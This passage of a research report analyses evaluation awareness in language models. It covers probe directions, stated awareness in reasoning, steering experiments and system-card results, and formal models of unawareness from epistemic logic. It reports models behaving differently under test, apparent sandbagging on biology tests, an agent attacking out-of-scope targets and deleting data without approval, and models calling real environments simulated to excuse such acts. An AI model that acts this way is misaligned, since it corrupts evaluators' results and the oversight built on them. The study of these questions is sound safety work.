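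The experimenter should then compare how these directions score new prompts, because two directions can be at a wide angle and still classify prompts the same way, as with the truth directions of Poulis and colleagues. If their classifications of new prompts as tests differed more than those of directions built from repeated samples of the same announcement, the readout would depend on wording as well as on the event. The experimenter would still have to rule out the possibility that the extra words had simply added their own traces to the direction, for instance by building directions from the same two sentence forms about an unrelated subject.

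## What models say and do when they are tested

A probe score is one possible sign that a model believes it is being tested. The model may also mention the test in its reasoning or answer, or act differently than it does in ordinary use. If these signs all measure the same belief, they should agree on which prompts the model takes to be tests.

A model's probe score can be positive far more often than the model mentions being tested, even if both reflect the same belief. Suppose a model has a single degree of belief that it is in a test. Its probe score counts as positive when that belief is above 0.3, but it mentions the test only when the belief is above 0.9. The model will then often have a positive probe score without mentioning the test, but the prompts on which it does mention the test should be the ones with the highest probe scores. Readouts of a single belief should rank prompts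 in the same order even if their thresholds differ, so rankings are better evidence than rates of whether the readouts agree.

### Probe scores and stated awareness in six models

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Farzaneh Heidari, Amin Memarian and Guillaume Rabusseau compared the first two readouts on six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built their directions much as Nguyen and colleagues did, from the last-token activations for 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair presented the same task, but one used wording like "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

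The directions were tested on 100 real user requests and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to say something false. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a supermarket manager whose boss wants to blame the store's closure on the area's safety instead of the store's finances. At the best layer, the directions had an AUROC above 0.7 for every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

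The other layers were less consistent. In the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5 at several of these layers. In Nemotron3-49B, the direction separated the two groups at the last token only in the earliest layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged its scores over all tokens, the AUROC in the middle and late layers was about 0.3, so MASK prompts looked more like ordinary use than the real user requests did. A cut-off chosen with two other benchmarks classified MASK prompts the wrong way round. Because its sign depends on the benchmark, the direction is a poor measure of the belief that a prompt is a test.

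Another model, GPT-5.4, scored stated awareness from 0 to 3 in three sampled outputs for each of 1,000 MASK prompts. A score of 1 means a weak or ambiguous hint, 2 means the tested model clearly recognises a possible test, and 3 means it also says it is adapting its answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the first.

| Model | Scored 1 or more | Scored 2 or 3 | Highest possible correlation with a probe |
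|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.43% | 0.17% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.27% | 0.10% | 0.39 |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.23% | 0.20% | 0.31 |
| Olmo3-32B | 6.10% | 0.13% | 0.41 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.30% | 0.10% | 0.20 |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.17% | 0.07% | 0.07 |

At least 93.9% of each model's outputs therefore showed no sign of awareness. This alone is compatible with a single belief that the models rarely express. More importantly, probe scores barely predicted which outputs would mention a test. The rank correlation between the two stayed between -0.19 and 0.19 in every model and layer.

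That figure understates how well the probe ranks the outputs, because a correlation with a rare event cannot be high. If a share *p* of the outputs shows awareness and the probe ranks all of them above all the others, the rank correlation is √(3*p*(1 − *p*)), which gives the last column of the table. The strongest correlation, 0.188 for Qwen3-32B, is almost half of its maximum. It corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 for picking out the outputs that mention a test, if the correlation has the right sign.

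The comparison with random directions is stronger evidence against the probe, which did no better than the best random direction in four of the six models. In Qwen3-32B, the best random direction reached a correlation of 0.134, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.67. This may be because MASK contains several types of prompt, and hints of awareness may be concentrated in one of them. All four examples that Heidari and colleagues quote come from prompts in which someone asks the model to confirm an earlier answer. Almost any direction will separate such prompts from the rest to some extent.

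The comparison also used only MASK prompts. If a model were equally confident that all of them were tests, the remaining variation in its probe scores would be noise and would not predict what the model says, even if a single belief governed both its scores and its statements. A fairer test would include ordinary requests and check whether probe scores also predict the false alarms.

### What counts as saying so

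Heidari and colleagues rescored the same outputs from 0 to 100, using a looser description of evaluation awareness. For the Olmo models trained further after pretraining, the share of outputs with a positive score rose from 3–6% to 57–67%. After correcting for chance, the two sets of scores hardly agreed on which outputs showed awareness.

The stricter scores are more believable because the looser instructions led to very high scores for outputs in which a model only reasoned about its assigned role, such as how a spokesperson should reply. In a sample of 80 outputs that scored 0 on the strict scale and at least 75 on the loose one, only four explicitly mentioned evaluation. But more than half of the outputs from the final Olmo models fell into this group, so if 5% of those mention evaluation, about 3% of all outputs mention it but score 0 on the strict scale. That is as large as the share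 that strict scoring identified in Olmo3-7B, though the estimate is very rough because it is based on four cases.

The weak hints are also ambiguous about what the model believes. One output raises the possibility that a user "might be testing" the model's ability to avoid confirming a controversy. Another suggests that a reporter is testing the model's confidence. These outputs may express the belief that a character in a role-play is testing the model, whereas the probe was built to detect the belief that a developer is running a benchmark.

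### How a direction can influence speech without predicting it

Adding the direction to the activations changed what models said, even though the direction barely predicted it. Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models this way on the MASK prompts. Steering towards the "AI evaluator" side raised the average awareness score by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, from starting points below 0.1. For the average to reach 1.5, at least a quarter of the outputs must have scored 2 or 3. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and some settings produced empty responses. Steering the other way did not reliably lower the scores, which were already close to zero.

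An example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose a model mentions a test whenever *s* + *r* is at least 5, where *s* is its position along the direction and *r* is everything else that affects what it says. On natural prompts, *s* varies between 0 and 1, while *r* is 5 for 5% of outputs and 0 for the rest. The model then mentions a test in 5% of its outputs whatever the value of *s*, so the correlation between *s* and mentioning a test is zero. If an experimenter adds 5 to *s*, the model mentions a test every time.

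Steering therefore tests *s* far outside its usual range, while the correlation measures how much its usual variation matters. At the higher strengths, the vector that Heidari and colleagues added was roughly as long as the activations. The direction also comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, so adding it may work like inserting those words into the prompt. If so, steering would make the model talk about evaluation without showing that the same direction carries the model's belief on an ordinary prompt. Steering with random vectors of equal length would help rule out a general effect of large changes, but Heidari and colleagues report such controls only for classification and correlation.

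### The direction during training

The developers of Olmo 3 have released versions from several stages of training, which allows a comparison between stages. The base model has only learned to predict text. After supervised fine-tuning, preference training teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones. The final "Think" version reasons before it answers. The table gives the share of outputs with an awareness score of at least 1.

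| Stage | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.73% | 3.37% |
| Preference training | 2.50% | 3.83% |
| Think | 3.23% | 6.10% |

The base models' activations already separated tests from user requests. Fine-tuning improved the separation and rotated the direction separating the two by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 degrees in the larger one. The direction hardly moved after that, with cosines of at least 0.998 between the directions from the last three stages.

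In the 32B model, stated awareness rose from 3.83% to 6.10% while the direction stayed the same. The later training may have made the model more likely to mention a suspicion it already had, perhaps only because it writes out more of its reasoning. The training could also have changed individual prompts' scores along the direction, which can happen without the direction itself changing.

Steering became more effective at each stage in the 7B model. The paper's abstract describes this as the general pattern, but in the 32B model the effect was strongest in the base version, weaker after the next two stages, and stronger again in the Think version. Bharadwaj and Kirk's *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (2026) traces stated awareness through the same stages. As Heidari and colleagues summarise it, awareness rose with fine-tuning, fell with preference training and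 rose again with reinforcement learning. Their own results follow this pattern in the 7B model but not in the 32B model.

### Classifying transcripts and changing conduct

Models may detect more about tests than they mention unprompted. In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify transcripts. Heidari and colleagues credit them with introducing the term "evaluation awareness" and showing that frontier models can tell evaluation transcripts from interactions that resemble deployment.

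This is good evidence against unawareness in the economists' sense, at least when someone raises the question, because a model cannot sort transcripts by a distinction it cannot draw. It is weaker evidence about what a model believes during its own tests. Asking the question brings the possibility to the model's attention, and "this transcript comes from an evaluation" expresses a different event from "I am being evaluated now". A model might classify many transcripts correctly and never consider, while writing code, whether it is being evaluated.

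In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied what a model does rather than what it says. They changed the activations of a model trained to behave differently when tested, which made its outputs more like those it would give in deployment. Heidari and colleagues took their 16 pairs of prompts from this work. Directions derived from contrasts between evaluators and real users have therefore influenced what some models say and how another behaves.

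That would be expected if a single internal state lay behind both readouts. But in Hua and colleagues' model, training had created the connection between recognising a test and acting differently. The experiment shows that such a connection can exist and that steering can act on it, but does not establish that models without that training have the same connection.

### Stated awareness in released systems

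Developers now report how often their models mention being tested, but they count different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It uses "oversight gaming" for cases where the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. A second model checks for both by reading the first model's written reasoning, and OpenAI notes that this cannot establish what caused the behaviour.

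OpenAI built one of its tests from 54,218 tasks in its employees' past use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had GPT-6 Astra continue from there, while another model simulated the tools' responses. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested the model in six environments designed to elicit deception or sabotage. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in real use. The rates for their study come from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

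| Model | Setting | Reasoning that mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated Codex tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated Codex tasks | 2.8% |
| Several models | The original Codex tasks | 0.76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
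| Six models | Test of respecting warnings | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| Six models | Comparable real use | 4.6% to 23.5% |

In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models mentioned a test far more often when they were in one, so their statements are evidence of whether they are being tested. But they also said many times during real work that they were in a test. If such a statement expresses a belief at all, the belief is false. An operator based on these statements would therefore have to represent belief instead of knowledge.

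The wording of the measure also matters for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost equally common in real use and in the simulated tasks. However, evaluation awareness was about 12 times as common in Astra's simulated runs as in the original ones. Part of that difference may arise because a mixture of models produced the original runs. But the two measures also cover different thoughts, since programmers with real jobs often think about how someone will judge their work without thinking that the work is not real.

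OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The two models still behaved similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz infers that future versions will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. He also suspects that the model did poorly on some biology tests because it noticed it was being tested and held back. Inferring a model's beliefs from poor performance is risky because poor performance has many other causes. Outside groups that tested the model's biological abilities also disagreed about whether it had improved.

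Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers the model's statements, internal representations and behaviour. The model's stated awareness of being tested was significantly higher than that of earlier models. Its internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but awareness had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### When awareness changes conduct

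Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. Researchers have often worried about the opposite, that models behave better when they know someone is testing them. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, so some of the gap may come from differences in the tasks.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test help explain the gap. When a model correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it mistook the test for one about resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. This makes sense because a warning in a file or a tool's response looks much like an injected instruction, which a model should ignore.

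An experiment by Hsu and Arnesen supports this explanation. Telling a model it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it the true purpose of the test raised the rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered it substantially.

To model these results, we have to split the test states by the purpose of the test. "This is a test" then expresses a large event, and "this is a test of whether I respect warnings" expresses a smaller event inside it. A model can believe the larger event without visibly changing its behavior, because its behavior depends on which smaller event it also believes. In such a case, a researcher who used changes in behavior to measure belief in the larger event would wrongly conclude that the model did not believe it was being tested, even though the test had been announced.

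OpenAI makes the same kind of distinction in one of its cybersecurity tests, where an agent attempts a difficult task near a vulnerable server that is off limits and serves as bait. OpenAI instructs the model that checks the agent's reasoning not to treat general knowledge of the evaluation as knowledge of the bait.

Stated awareness of being tested does not explain why GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the simulated Codex tasks. Astra's runs contained 34 serious violations, such as deleting data without approval, 53% fewer than the 73 in Sol's runs. On tasks where neither model mentioned a test, OpenAI found a reduction of about 57%. If Astra had behaved better mainly because of suspicions it stated, its advantage should have shrunk on those tasks. The comparison cannot rule out an effect from suspicions that Astra did not state.

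The UK AI Security Institute could not determine whether awareness affected Astra's conduct in simulated hacking challenges. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their assignments. A model that says "this is simulated" may therefore be stating a belief that guides its action, or excusing an action it would have taken anyway.

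Steering provides more direct evidence. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model called out its evaluators or refused to answer in about 13% of alignment tests in 2025. Anthropic found internal features for concepts such as fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. The same intervention changed both what the model said and what it did, as we would expect if they had a shared cause. But the features were broad, and suppressing a general sense of suspicion could affect caution and speech separately. The steered model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

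Other studies disagree about whether stated awareness has any effect of its own. Heidari and colleagues describe several of them:

- Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, inserted statements of awareness into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on benchmark behaviour.
- Aranguri and Bloom (2026), in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, found that such statements made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark.
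- Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, fine-tuned models on documents about the design of evaluations. The models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

The first two results may both be right, because they concern different models and benchmarks. The third shows that models can change their behavior on tests without saying they are aware of being tested, so a model's silence is not evidence that its test result is unaffected.

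### One belief, several, or poor measurement?

When two readouts disagree, the modeller first has to check whether they concern the same event. In many of the disagreements above, they do not. The probe contrasts an AI evaluator with a real user, the hints in MASK outputs mostly concern a suspicious user, and conduct in Hsu and Arnesen's test depends on the test's purpose. A single belief operator can represent a model that believes one of these events and not another, so these readouts do not contradict each other.

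Poor measurement accounts for much of the remaining mismatch between probe scores and what models say. Probe scores depend on the framings used to build the probe, and Heidari and colleagues' probe rarely predicted speech better than the best random direction. Their measure of speech changed from about 3% to 58% for Olmo3-7B when they loosened the scoring instructions. With measures this unstable, we would expect a low correlation between probe scores and speech even if the same belief determined both.

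Some evidence also points to a shared state that models express only occasionally. *Logits as a New Monitor for Evaluation Awareness* (Aranguri, 2026) measures the probability a model assigns to sentences about being evaluated, whether or not it writes them. According to Heidari and colleagues, these probabilities separate test prompts from deployment prompts before the model begins to reason. A model that doesn't mention being tested may therefore have been close to doing so. Anthropic made a similar assumption in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025). The model often mentioned being tested in three families of very similar scenarios, so Anthropic presumed that it was also aware in the variants where it said nothing, and withheld the full results. This was a sensible precaution, but Anthropic assumed the threshold account and did not test it.

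A proper test would measure probe scores, speech and conduct on the same mixture of tests and ordinary requests, and repeat each measurement to estimate the noise. Researchers could then follow Smolin and Wilder, infer one hidden degree of belief per prompt from two of the readouts, and check how well it predicts the third. Heidari and colleagues already have two readouts for the same MASK prompts. They did not use MASK's own method of scoring honesty, which could serve as the measure of conduct.

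If the readouts still ranked prompts differently, the modeller would need one operator per readout. This would not violate event sufficiency, which constrains each readout separately, but "the model believes it is being tested" would be incomplete until someone specified the readout. Combining the operators would still require choosing a rule. If a model believes an event only when every readout is positive, these six open-weight models almost never believe that they are in a test, because they almost never say so. If one positive readout is enough, they may believe it on most test prompts and on many ordinary ones.

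## What the findings allow formal models of agents unaware of a test to claim

A negative reading from the chosen readout still needs interpreting. A network that does not recognise a test may believe it is in deployment, may be unsure, or may not consider the possibility of a test at all. Only the last is unawareness, and the four-state example makes the distinction precise.

### A network that responds only to format

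The network from the start of this report treats every benchmark-style prompt as a test and concludes nothing from a casual one. Its possibility set is {TB} in TB and DB, and {TC, DC} in TC and DC. It therefore falsely believes in DB that it is being tested, and in TC and DC it does not know whether it is. However, it is not unaware of tests, because in TC and DC it believes that it lacks the belief that it is being tested.

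The same holds for all sixteen events. The network's beliefs depend only on format, so if it lacks a belief in one state, it also lacks that belief in the other state with the same format, whether casual or benchmark-style. Because the network is also never wrong about the format, whenever it lacks a belief, it believes that it lacks it. Plausibility rules this out for an unaware agent.

Other networks of this kind give the same result. A network that takes every casual prompt for deployment has a false belief in TC, and one that concludes nothing from either format is ignorant in all four states. Neither is unaware of anything, as long as it identifies the format correctly.

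Existing formal models of AI testing also describe ignorance. For example, *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses an AI that cannot tell tests from deployment but chooses how often to misbehave by weighing the risk of getting caught in a test. An agent unaware of tests would not weigh that risk.

### Assuming that the network is unaware

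Now suppose a casual prompt never leads the network to consider the possibility of a test. The network is then unaware of the event {TB, TC} in the states TC and DC, so U({TB, TC}) = {TC, DC}.

But {TC, DC} is also the event that the prompt is casual. By AU introspection, the network is unaware of its own unawareness, so by event sufficiency it is unaware that the prompt is casual. By KU introspection, it never knows that the prompt is casual, although we assumed that it responds to exactly this feature.

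Adding casual states in which the network does think of tests would avoid the coincidence, but the theorem of Dekel and colleagues applies to any number of states. Under weak necessitation, a network that is unaware of tests in TC is unaware of every event there and knows none of them. If the states also specified which city is the capital of France, the network would not know that either.

A model that keeps all of the theorem's assumptions cannot describe a chatbot that reads a casual question and answers it correctly, if the chatbot's answers express what it knows. The modeller therefore has to drop at least one assumption. Several replies to the theorem keep event-based content and relax another assumption, but the evidence from stated answers makes event sufficiency a natural one to try dropping.

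### Listing sentences instead of events

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed a logic in which an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, set out the general version, which has three parts:

- An agent implicitly believes a sentence if the sentence is true in every state it considers possible.
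- Each state has an awareness set, which is a list of the sentences the agent is aware of in that state.
- An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes the sentence and the sentence is on the list.

The list may contain any sentences at all, and it can include a sentence without including its logical equivalents.

Suppose the network in the example keeps the same possibility sets. In TB and DB, its list contains every sentence, while in TC and DC it contains every sentence except those that mention testing or deployment. The table shows the result in TC.

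| Sentence | Event | On the list? | Explicitly believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt is casual | {TC, DC} | Yes | Yes |
| The prompt is casual or it is not | Ω | Yes | Yes |
| This is a test or it is not | Ω | No | No |
| The network does not know that it is unaware of the possibility that this is a test | Ω | No | No |

The last three sentences express the same event, but the network believes only one of them, so event sufficiency fails. Every other assumption of the theorem holds if we read "know" as explicit belief. In TC and DC, any sentence about the network's own beliefs about tests or awareness of them mentions testing, so it is not on the list. Plausibility and AU introspection therefore hold. KU introspection also holds in TB and DB, because the network considers only TB possible in both, and in TB it is aware of everything. Weak necessitation holds because "s implies s" is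 on the list whenever s is.

We now have a network that is unaware of tests but can still answer questions about the prompt, or about Paris if we add sentences about Paris.

Halpern and Rêgo call this kind of awareness "generated by primitive propositions", because the agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of all the basic sentences in it. They note that several standard models in economics are special cases. In such models, an agent that is unaware of a specific fact can never know that it is unaware of that fact. To let an agent know that there is something it is unaware of, Halpern and Rêgo add sentences that begin "there is something such that". For example, a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist knows that the oncologist is aware of relevant things the doctor is not, without knowing what they are. Similarly, a language model could believe that it has overlooked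 something about a conversation and still be unaware that the conversation might be a test.

### What the lists cost

If the lists are generated from basic sentences, a network should treat "this is a test" and "it is false that this is not a test" alike. Both contain the same basic sentence, so either both are on the list or neither is. They are also true in the same states, so the network believes both or neither. Many of the violations in models' stated answers involve treating such pairs differently. Gu and Chen's models sometimes answered a question and its double negation differently, which no list generated from basic sentences can represent.

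The fuller version of Fagin and Halpern's article, also called *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning*, allows arbitrary lists for a similar reason: restricting awareness to basic sentences is not enough to model reasoning with limited resources. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) presents a logic in the same tradition that also lets an agent explicitly know a sentence without knowing its equivalents.

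With arbitrary lists, however, the modeller can fit any data. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, present a theorem that for every finite set of sentences, some awareness structure has an agent that knows exactly those sentences. The construction is simple:

1. Let the agent consider no state possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the states it considers possible, so it implicitly believes everything.
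2. Put exactly the chosen sentences on its list.

Suppose a network accepts "this is a test" and rejects its double negation. The modeller lists the first sentence and omits the second, and the model fits perfectly. If the network had done the reverse, the modeller would have listed the second instead. Halpern and Pucella also show that no general principle about knowledge holds in all such structures, only the laws of propositional logic.

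Requiring the agent to consider at least one state possible restores a limit on which beliefs the model can describe, because all the agent's explicit beliefs must then be true together in some state. The model can no longer describe a network that believes both "this is a test" and "this is not a test". But it still allows an agent to believe "A and B" without believing "A", so the requirement rules out little besides contradictory beliefs.

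Awareness sets also don't help with degrees of belief. In the probabilistic version, the probability of a sentence is the total probability of the states where it is true, whether or not it is in the awareness set, so equivalent sentences always get the same probability. Paleka and colleagues found that o1-mini often gave clearly different forecasts for paraphrases. If those forecasts are its degrees of belief, awareness sets cannot represent them. Halpern and Pucella show that impossible worlds, where a sentence may be true and its equivalent false, can. But if every world the agent considers may be impossible, a single sentence can have any probability from 0 to 1.

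Halpern and Pucella conclude that anyone who uses an awareness structure has to explain where the lists come from. They also discuss an alternative, algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows whatever its algorithm answers "yes" to. This approach suits a language model when its stated answers are used as the readout, since the network is the algorithm. But it only records the answers unless the modeller can say something general about how the algorithm works.

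Researchers would do better to set the lists using one kind of measurement and then use them to predict another. They could use probes and steering to find the prompts on which the distinction between test and deployment affects a network's processing. They would put sentences about testing on the list for those prompts only, then predict the network's answers and choices on new tasks. If the predictions failed, the researchers could not repair the model by rewriting the lists.

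### Does the theorem rule out unawareness of a test?

It is tempting to conclude from the theorem that no language model can be unaware of a test and still know things. This would follow only if every assumption held for the network in question. Event sufficiency already fails for some readouts. The case for plausibility depends on what "aware" means, and Elliott distinguishes four senses:

- being able to entertain a possibility
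- attending to it
- having considered it in one's reasoning
- being able to derive it within a given time

Capable language models are not unaware of tests in the first sense. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models distinguished evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts with AUROCs above 0.75 when asked to do so. If a current model is unaware of a test, then, it is most likely not attending to the possibility or has not considered it.

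Plausibility is least convincing for these senses. It implies that an agent is aware of everything it knows. Fritz and Lederman object that you know there are more than four stars in the universe, but you were probably not attending to the number of stars before you read this sentence. Elliott also sees no strong reason to assume that agents attend to everything they believe. A language model may have learned from its training data that developers test their models. If this counts as knowledge, plausibility implies that the model is aware of it even while translating a recipe.

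The theorem supports the claim that if a network knows some things and is unaware of others, at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false of it. Strong evidence of such unawareness would therefore be evidence against the standard model, but it would not show which assumption to drop.

### Do violations of event sufficiency show unawareness?

Some networks treat equivalent sentences differently. This removes one obstacle to modelling them as unaware of a test, but it gives no reason to think they are unaware.

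Violating event sufficiency is neither necessary nor sufficient for unawareness. A network could consider in every conversation whether it is being tested, yet have a list that contains every sentence except those with a double negation. It would then violate event sufficiency whenever it believed that it was being tested, without ever overlooking the possibility. In Fagin and Halpern's terms it would be "unaware" of the doubly negated sentences, but only in the sense that it could not process them. Conversely, in Fritz and Lederman's three-state model, an agent is unaware of an event although event sufficiency holds throughout.

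The observed violations are also mostly of the wrong kind, because they concern two sentences about the same subject, whereas the crucial substitution in the proof goes from tests to an unrelated subject such as rain. A network might fail on double negations only because they are hard to parse, and we could not infer from that failure whether it can have beliefs about rain without any thought of tests.

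### What evidence of unawareness would look like

Economists have a more direct criterion, based on choices. *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2012) defines an event as null for an agent if changing what happens in that event never affects the agent's choices. An agent that is unaware of an event treats both the event and its negation as null, whereas an agent that gives the event probability zero treats only the event as null.

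Schipper illustrates this with someone buying a firm that might face a costly lawsuit. The buyer can choose between three contracts that are otherwise identical:

1. The buyer is liable for the lawsuit.
2. The seller is liable for the lawsuit.
3. The seller is liable, but the buyer pays the seller extra if there is no lawsuit.

A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between the first and second contracts but prefers the second to the third. A buyer who is certain there will be a lawsuit is indifferent between the second and third but prefers the second to the first. Assigning probability zero to one of these outcomes cannot explain why a buyer is indifferent between all three contracts, because a lawsuit and its absence cannot both have probability zero. Such a buyer may have missed the clauses in a long document.

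Adapting this to tests is harder than it looks. Suppose a coding agent can choose a plan that does damage only in a test, by crashing the grading software, or one that does damage only in real use, by deleting a customer's files. An agent that never thinks of tests will presumably still avoid deleting files, so it will make the same choices as an agent certain it is in deployment.

To separate the two, both consequences would have to depend on a condition that only an agent aware of the distinction would take into account. For example, a tool's documentation could say that one option incurs a fee "in evaluation sessions" and another incurs the same fee "in all other sessions". But reading such a clause could make the agent aware of the possibility, just as asking it directly could.

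The experimenter could bury the clauses in long documentation, as in a real contract, and add clauses about, say, the time of day that are just as hard to notice. An agent that responded to the time-of-day clauses but ignored both clauses about evaluation would be a good candidate for unawareness. The experimenter would also have to show that the agent cares about the fee, and repeat the choices often enough to distinguish indifference from noise. Even then, the agent might have read the evaluation clauses and forgotten them.

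A model's silence about tests is much weaker evidence of unawareness. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates unprompted evaluation awareness, where a model mentions a test in its reasoning or output, from prompted evaluation awareness, where it can tell evaluation data from deployment data when asked. A model with only prompted awareness can think of tests, but it may not have thought of one, or it may have thought of one without mentioning it.

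### When a probe fires

A positive probe score on a single prompt does not establish that the model believes it is being tested. A claim about the model's belief has to specify the readout and cut-off used, because probe scores, statements and conduct often disagree. It also has to specify the event the belief is about, since a probe may detect a benchmark-like format or the presence of an observer instead of a test.

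Small details of the prompts can change how a probe classifies them. When Devbunova first rewrote user requests as multiple-choice questions, some of the rewrites accidentally included answers, and the standard probe classified 55–70% of them as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe classified 94–95% as tests, although the requests still came from ordinary users.

Directions built from different announcements of a test agree poorly, so a researcher should build several and report how closely they agree on the prompt in question. Asking the model directly has a similar problem, because the best way to ask also varies. *EvalDetectBench* reports that prompts chosen for one family of models do not carry over to others, and that a fixed set of prompts can understate a model's ability by up to 0.08 in AUROC.

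The UK institute's study adds a useful control. Its researchers summarised tasks from colleagues' real use of a coding agent, then ran them in evaluation software. A model that suspects a test because the task looks odd should also suspect one when the task comes from a real user. If it suspects a test only in the evaluation software, something in that environment reveals the test. A probe that fires in both settings may still measure a belief, but the belief is false in real use.

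A good probe is better evidence that a model is aware of the distinction between tests and deployment than evidence of which one it believes it is in. If the probe's scores separate tests from deployment across many framings, and steering along the probe's direction changes the model's behavior as expected, the distinction affects the model's processing. The model is then not unaware of the distinction, at least on those prompts, whatever it believes about any one of them. A low score on a single prompt could mean that the model believes it is in deployment, is uncertain, or is unaware of the distinction.

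Evaluators sometimes have to act without settling any of this. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. The possibility that the model behaved differently in tests than in deployment was enough for that decision, but it is not enough to support the formal claims in the table.

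| Claim | Formal assumptions | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model believes that it is being tested, truly or falsely | A belief operator on events, with belief allowed to be false | A named readout with a cut-off, positive across several framings, that falls when the prompt gives an innocent reason for its format |
| The model is unsure whether it is being tested | The model considers both test and deployment states possible | Intermediate confidence, or choices that respond both to what would happen in a test and to what would happen in deployment |
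| The model violates event sufficiency | A list of states fixed in advance, and one readout | Equivalent sentences in the same context get readings that differ by more than repeated readings do, and the model demonstrably understands both |
| The model is unaware of the test, and its beliefs are event-based | Event sufficiency, with another assumption of the theorem dropped or weakened | Choices ignore clauses about tests and clauses about ordinary use but respond to comparable clauses about other things, and there is an independent reason to drop the chosen assumption |
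| The model is unaware of the test, and its beliefs depend on sentences | Awareness sets generated from basic sentences, without event sufficiency | The same pattern of choices, and awareness sets fixed beforehand that correctly predict new answers |
| The model knows some things, so it cannot be unaware of a test | Event sufficiency, real states, the three axioms and weak necessitation, all in every state | Separate support for each assumption in the chosen sense of "aware", including equal treatment of the pair of sentences used in the proof |
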